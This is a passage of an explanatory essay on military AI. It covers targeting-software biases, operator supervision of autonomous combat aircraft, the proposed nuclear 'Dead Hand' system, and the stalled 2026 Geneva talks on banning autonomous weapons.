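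The difference matters in the carrier example if the software discards the long-range attack before it calculates any scores. A commander who values a jet at −1,000 then approves a close attack worth 300 points without learning that an attack worth 400 was available. The system includes her values, as the officers wanted, but they don't affect which attack she approves.

Talbert's evidence is suggestive but limited. In 2003, crews of the Patriot air-defense system trusted its automated threat classifications over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to two friendly aircraft being shot down. He concedes that the crews could see the contrary evidence, so this was not an example of the triage trap. He also cites reports that Israeli operators spent little time reviewing targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender, but notes that the reports are politically contested.

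Talbert's closest example comes from a training exercise in which he played the enemy. His team's AI was monitoring hotel cameras and missed a man who left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The software had ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches elsewhere. After another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognized his uneven walk. Talbert offered the episode as an illustration, not as proof. The team could correct the mistake because it had kept the footage and somebody had time to look at it.

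An enemy can deliberately cause such failures. Talbert cites public reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons, and one side lost about half its force. An enemy who learns what the software ranks highly can deploy many decoys that match it.

His main remedy is military doctrine that requires software to show rival explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even when this takes longer. He also proposed several changes to how people work with it:

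- The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorizes the attack.
- The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment.
- Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it.
- The person authorizing a strike should state in one sentence why this target qualifies now.

Talbert would relax some of these rules for defense against missiles and drone swarms, where survival depends on seconds. He wants the delay for deliberate strikes, where a mistake could widen a war. He admits that the rules require extra staff and that tired people may start giving the one-sentence reason without thinking. Only the doctrine on what software must display deals directly with missing options, because the other measures improve a person's judgment of a target already on the screen.

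He repeats the claim that US policy "still requires a human in the decision-making loop", a myth Horowitz had tried to dispel. The error does not undermine his argument, because if a person who merely confirms the machine's output is "functionally absent", as he puts it, requiring that person's presence would not help much.

### Supervising a machine that surprises its operator

Even when a commander has seen every option and chosen well, the machine may carry out the order in an unexpected way. Major Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first Air Force pilot to operate an uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft. He now works at the headquarters of Air Combat Command and has reviewed its draft operating manuals for these aircraft. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) argued that operators need guidance on judging whether a machine that surprises them is "smart or broken".

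Pilots usually treat unexpected behavior as a malfunction. The new aircraft run on agents, trained software that finds its own way to complete a task. If one corner of a patrol area closes, an agent may cut across the area instead of following the new boundary, because that covers more ground. Operators lose the benefit of such software if they override every surprise, but they risk a collision if they never do.

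Search proposed an "agent manual" for all aircraft using the same control software. It would rate each task by its difficulty for the agent, which may differ greatly from its difficulty for a person. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to the same mission in an area of another shape. Simulators would show how reliably the agent performs each task, and operators would check whether the day's conditions resembled those in its training.

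The rating would also depend on how much attention the operator can spare. A fighter pilot chasing an enemy at top speed might manage one instruction every five minutes, while someone supervising patrols in fixed areas could perhaps handle hundreds of aircraft. The same agent may therefore be safe under one supervisor and unsafe under another. A rule that only requires human supervision would not account for this difference.

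Search expects that an agent could one day control an entire flight "except for target selection and weapon employment". He gives no reason for the exception, but it makes him more cautious than Horowitz, who was willing to consider later versions of these aircraft hunting bombers and firing on their own. Search blurs the exception somewhat by also listing the timing of weapon release among the tasks that a manual could rate.

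Search's own test flight suggests a reason for treating attacks separately from maneuvers. When the agent made an inappropriate turn, he commanded the aircraft onto a heading planned beforehand. He had controlled conditions and an expert on call, which a pilot in combat will lack, but the mistake was reversible. Operators can judge surprising maneuvers on their merits when they have time to correct a bad one, but they usually can't correct the mistake after an agent fires at the wrong aircraft.

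### The nuclear "Dead Hand"

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, proposed applying the idea of advance decisions to nuclear retaliation. Both were specialists in nuclear command. Adam Lowther worked at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, taught at the Air Force Institute of Technology. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six. An enemy who expected to strike before the president could give an order might be tempted to try.

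Lowther and McGiffin considered building forces better able to survive a first strike, attacking first on warning, and placing missiles near enemies to put those enemies under the same pressure. They found drawbacks in all of these and added another option, in which the president would approve responses in advance and an AI system would detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and order it.

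The name comes from a Soviet system, also called Perimeter. According to a later War on the Rocks article, Perimeter watched for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level official, who would make the final decision. The American system would have gone further by assessing the attack and choosing the response itself.

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarized the proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". That describes the system fairly, but Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to it than the phrase suggests. They wrote that the United States "may need" such a system, that AI was "no panacea", and that their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions. They returned to the idea in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks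 in March 2024.

Under the division of labor that DeWees and colleagues later proposed, the president would still have made the value judgment, by deciding beforehand what response each kind of attack deserved. The machine would have determined the facts, including whether an attack was happening. In this case, determining the facts is the most dangerous part. As an invented example, suppose such a system runs constantly and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 31 percent. Switching the system on only in a crisis would reduce the number of days at risk, but its information is worst on those days.

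In *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction and a contributing editor of the site, attacked the proposal on that point. He noted that Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player always knows where the pieces are. In a nuclear crisis, enemies feed false data to sensors and may destroy the sensors and communications links, so a computer cannot be sure that what it detects is real. O'Brien admitted that people would struggle too, but he saw no sign that a machine would do better.

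He also denied that the threat was new. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary long-range missile over a long flight, so it gives more warning. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien did not discuss the six-minute hypersonic cruise missile separately, but some of his remedies would help against it. The United States could add mobile command posts, or send missile submarines to sea with a "Letter of Last Resort", orders to follow if the government has been destroyed. Deterrence requires an enemy to expect retaliation, which can come hours later from a submarine that survived. Lowther and McGiffin did not explain why the missile submarines already at sea would not be enough.

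The letter is also a decision made in advance, but unlike with the Dead Hand, a human crew has to establish that the government is gone before acting on it. O'Brien therefore did not object to every advance decision, and he welcomed AI as "a decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself". In 1962, American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that linked the photographs in time could have warned leaders who were planning to bomb and invade the island.

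Governments have moved toward his position. On November 16, 2024, the American and Chinese leaders met in Lima and issued a joint affirmation on nuclear weapons and AI. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) starts from that affirmation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, cited it as evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Such a consensus rules out the Dead Hand but does not solve Talbert's problem, because a president with six minutes, one computer assessment and one recommended response would have very little left to decide.

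## Should a treaty ban autonomous weapons?

Most states in the UN's Geneva talks want binding rules, usually a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest, but Russia and the United States have kept negotiations from starting. In November 2026 the talks ended with an agreement to keep working on a text until 2028. The War on the Rocks articles most relevant to a treaty are about whether states could check each other's compliance and how far existing law regulates these weapons.

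### From expert meetings to deadlock

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. After three years of informal discussion, members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. It first met in November 2017, and members then agreed to two more meetings in 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). That year Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Russia, the United States and several other military powers refused. Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban 'Killer Robots'?* (2019) counted 26 governments behind a ban. China was one of them, but it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their research, development or production.

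In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles. Germany called these a "politically binding regulation", according to Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink*. Russia saw no need for new law. By the autumn of 2021 most members favored a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021). But the review conference that December did not open negotiations, and the expert meetings of March and July 2022 got no further. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed major military powers for repeatedly blocking what the majority wanted.

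Supporters then moved some of the debate to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 and held consultations in New York in May 2025. Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* read this support as a sign that many states wanted to escape the CCW's consensus rule. Another forum could also cover police use of these weapons, which is outside the CCW's mandate, as the campaigner Verity Coyle pointed out in Fortune (2021). But Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the formal talks stayed in Geneva. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a 2026 deadline for starting treaty negotiations.

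### The review conference of November 2026

CCW members decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a decision. The convention's protocols bind only the states that accept them, yet the consensus rule lets a government that dislikes a protocol prevent everyone else from writing it under the CCW. That government can also object earlier, to an agenda, an expert report or a single verb in a mandate.

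All of this happened in 2026. In September the expert group adopted a report that Russia and the United States had weakened, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. When the review conference opened on November 16, Russia blocked the agenda. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed launching negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the week. Løvold followed what happened to the mandate:

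- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- By about 2:00 on Saturday morning, supporters had given up the commitment to a binding protocol. They now offered to negotiate an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions.
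- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Supporters kept conceding because their only options were a text that Russia would accept or no text. Løvold's title also blames Washington, and he reports that American diplomats helped weaken the earlier drafts, but he describes Russia as the country that refused on the last night. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also reported that advocacy groups blamed the obstruction largely on Russia.

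The members will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, expects them to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Keeping the word "negotiate" would not have guaranteed a treaty, since Russia would still have had a veto. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" probably matters more, because the members have not agreed that the instrument should forbid anything.

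### What would a two-tier treaty forbid?

Few governments now propose to ban every weapon that meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, a definition that covers ship defenses navies have used for decades. The usual proposal has two tiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those that target people directly. States could keep the others, subject to limits on the kinds of target and on the area, duration, situation and scale of use.

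The Phalanx gun, which fires at incoming missiles, would fall in the second tier. Horowitz's imagined aircraft that hunts enemy bombers most likely would too, provided its commanders limited where and how long it flew. A drone that searches a field for soldiers and attacks whomever it finds would be illegal. The ICRC's line falls roughly where commanders can no longer judge reliably in advance.

China also supports two tiers but defines the first so narrowly that it would ban almost nothing. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from a law-of-war center at West Point, explains that a 2022 Chinese working paper would prohibit only weapons that are lethal, act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The drone in the field would escape the ban if its operator could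 call it back, or if its software did not change after launch. Any weapon with all five traits would already be unlawful, because humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks. China can therefore support this ban in Geneva without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

That is the best evidence for the objection about definitions. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argued that states first need a definition built on practical categories. Supporters of the ICRC's approach can answer that a treaty does not have to define "autonomy" in general if it says which targets a machine may select. But "targets people directly" also needs interpreting, because a weapon that searches for trucks is formally aimed at objects, no matter who is driving them.

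### Can anyone verify it?

A search for War on the Rocks articles published since 2018 on the Geneva talks, a ban, or arms control for military AI found only a few relevant to a treaty. None of them argued directly for or against one. The search was limited, so it doesn't show what the outlet or most of its contributors think.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), published on August 19, covers verification most fully. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, wrote about agreements on training AI models and did not discuss weapons. In his test case, the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let a joint body monitor it. He thought both might accept this if each valued warning of the other's progress more than the chance to surprise the other.

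Daley mainly argued that better monitoring can make agreement harder. An inspector who learns enough to confirm compliance also learns secrets, so the inspected state restricts access. The restrictions leave doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks expose more secrets, and the cycle starts again. AI speeds up this cycle because software that detects cheating can also extract other intelligence from the same data. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley noted that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

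A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than Daley's case. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, which outsiders can see. Targeting software can run on a small computer inside a drone, and the torpedo that is semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its orders looks the same either way. To prove that a person chose each target, an army would have to open its mission records, which would show an enemy how it finds targets. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* quotes Horowitz telling The Economist that such arms control is "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques".

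Kallenborn (2025), a researcher at King's College London, answered that investigators could look for violations after the event through drone forensics, the examination of recovered aircraft and their data. This would avoid intrusive inspections in peacetime, but it depends on finding wreckage in good condition. A recovered chip might also show only that a drone was able to select targets, not whether it did so on that flight. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) published *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* in the Texas National Security Review, a journal that the University of Texas launched with War on the Rocks. They suggested regulating what outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, weight and payload, or restricting computing hardware, and thought such agreements might be feasible "in some cases". A limit on payload could cap the damage each drone does, but it would not reveal who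 chose the target.

Armies have largely kept to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, even though it has no inspectors. They had little need for such lasers, but they do want weapons that work when the enemy jams communications. Daley's most useful suggestion for Geneva may be to test verification methods first. Scientists from many countries spent two decades trying out methods for detecting nuclear explosions before governments adopted many of their ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. CCW members could spend part of their two years finding out what drone forensics can establish, although Daley warned that AI moves too fast for another twenty-year study.

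### Rivals, existing law and precision

Frank Kendall, a human rights lawyer who was secretary of the Air Force when it began developing its collaborative combat aircraft, supports arms control only if it is "meaningful and enforceable" (*Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the "Stop the Killer Robot" Debate* expressed the fear about rivals more strongly, arguing that a ban on military AI would leave law-abiding countries less able to defend themselves. Brecher, Niemi and Hill had used a prisoner's dilemma to reason the same way on War on the Rocks in 2016.

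Campaigners argue that a treaty can change the behavior even of states that refuse to join. They cite the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW and without the largest military powers. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* argued that those bans had "dramatically altered" what non-members do, and Bode et al. (2023) likewise wanted willing states to lead their own process. The precedent has looked weaker since 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Governments close to an enemy outside a treaty may not stay in it, and they are the most likely to want autonomous weapons.

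A narrower ban on machines that hunt people has a better chance, because a state that accepts it can still defend itself against missiles and ships. In his War on the Rocks article of October 5, 2026, Summers gave Western governments a reason for restraint that does not depend on rivals. He wrote that the alliance had drawn strength from its moral legitimacy for eighty years. He was discussing decision-support software, but the reasoning also applies to weapons, at least for governments that think they have such legitimacy to lose.

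Russia gives a different reason for opposing a treaty, which is that "faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms" is enough. The War on the Rocks contributors who discussed weapons reviews, Horowitz in May 2025 and Wood and Hamilton in September 2026, also worked within existing law, but none claimed that good reviews make a treaty unnecessary.

Existing law forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who surrender, but it does not limit how long a machine may search after a commander last knew the facts. That omission is the best reply to those who say existing law is enough. The ICRC's limits on area and duration would set such a limit. A government that already restricts its weapons in this way would lose little by accepting the rule, so the claim that existing law suffices is a weak reason for refusing to write the limits down.

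Supporters of autonomy also hope that machines will hit the right target more often than frightened or tired people do. DeWees and colleagues made a related argument on War on the Rocks, that software estimates probabilities better than pilots. The ICRC replied that today's most technologically advanced wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", with no better outcomes for civilians. That does not refute the claim about individual strikes, since a war's death toll also depends on what armies choose to attack and how often. But if the share of strikes that go wrong halves and an army carries out four times as many strikes, twice as many go wrong. A ban on machines that target people would give up a possible gain in accuracy, but nobody has published good evidence of its size.

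### The Political Declaration

The United States prefers non-binding commitments. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, it launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Its supporters pledge to use military AI in line with international law and within "a responsible human chain of command and control". They should also conduct legal reviews, test systems, train operators, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09. The declaration is broader than the Geneva talks because it covers decision-support software as well as weapons.

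Governments join the declaration by endorsing it, so nobody can veto it. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) reported 32 endorsing states by November 1, 2023, and Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* later reported 47. Horowitz presented the declaration and the directive together as a model for countries writing their own policies. The declaration may well improve testing in armies that had no rules, but it cannot do what treaty supporters want because it prohibits no weapon and has no penalty for a state that ignores it.

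It is unclear how actively the Trump administration supports the declaration. Enthusiasm for a similar set of voluntary agreements has fallen. More than 60 countries backed the document from the 2024 Seoul summit on responsible military AI, but only 35 of 85 participants signed its successor, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

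### Reported killings in Ukraine

Campaigners long described a ban as preventive. On the eve of the November conference, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argued in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that autonomous weapons were already killing people. By his account, a swarm of ten drones had struck a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers after AI identified the targets. A Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told reporters, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If this account is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons under the US definition, and the ICRC's proposal would have banned them. Kokhanovskyy's remark also implies that the drones would kill a soldier who tried to surrender.

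The evidence is thin. Much of it comes from a manufacturer with a product to promote, and one of the news reports that Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites has a headline about a "one-time test". He also says that such machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The briefing he cites for this has a headline about Russian developers using AI to build software for attack drones, but using AI to build the software would not by itself show that a drone chose its victims. Some months before the conference, the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had ever used such weapons, Swissinfo reported.

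Other accounts give a much higher figure. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes daily casualties from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Part of the gap may come from how "autonomous" is defined. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian air bases, people chose the targets and the drones could finish the attack alone if they lost contact. That makes the drones semi-autonomous, like a homing missile, though a news report may well call them autonomous.

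States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. It is probably too late to do that with autonomous weapons, but the Associated Press reported in November that widespread use had not begun, so a treaty could still come early. Its chances depend on which weapons it bans. Ukraine is unlikely to give up drones that keep flying at a chosen target through jamming, but it could keep them under a ban on machines that select people as targets. Enforcement looks harder, since detailed press reports of the Bakhmut attack appeared only about two years after it happened, and a manufacturer was among the main sources.
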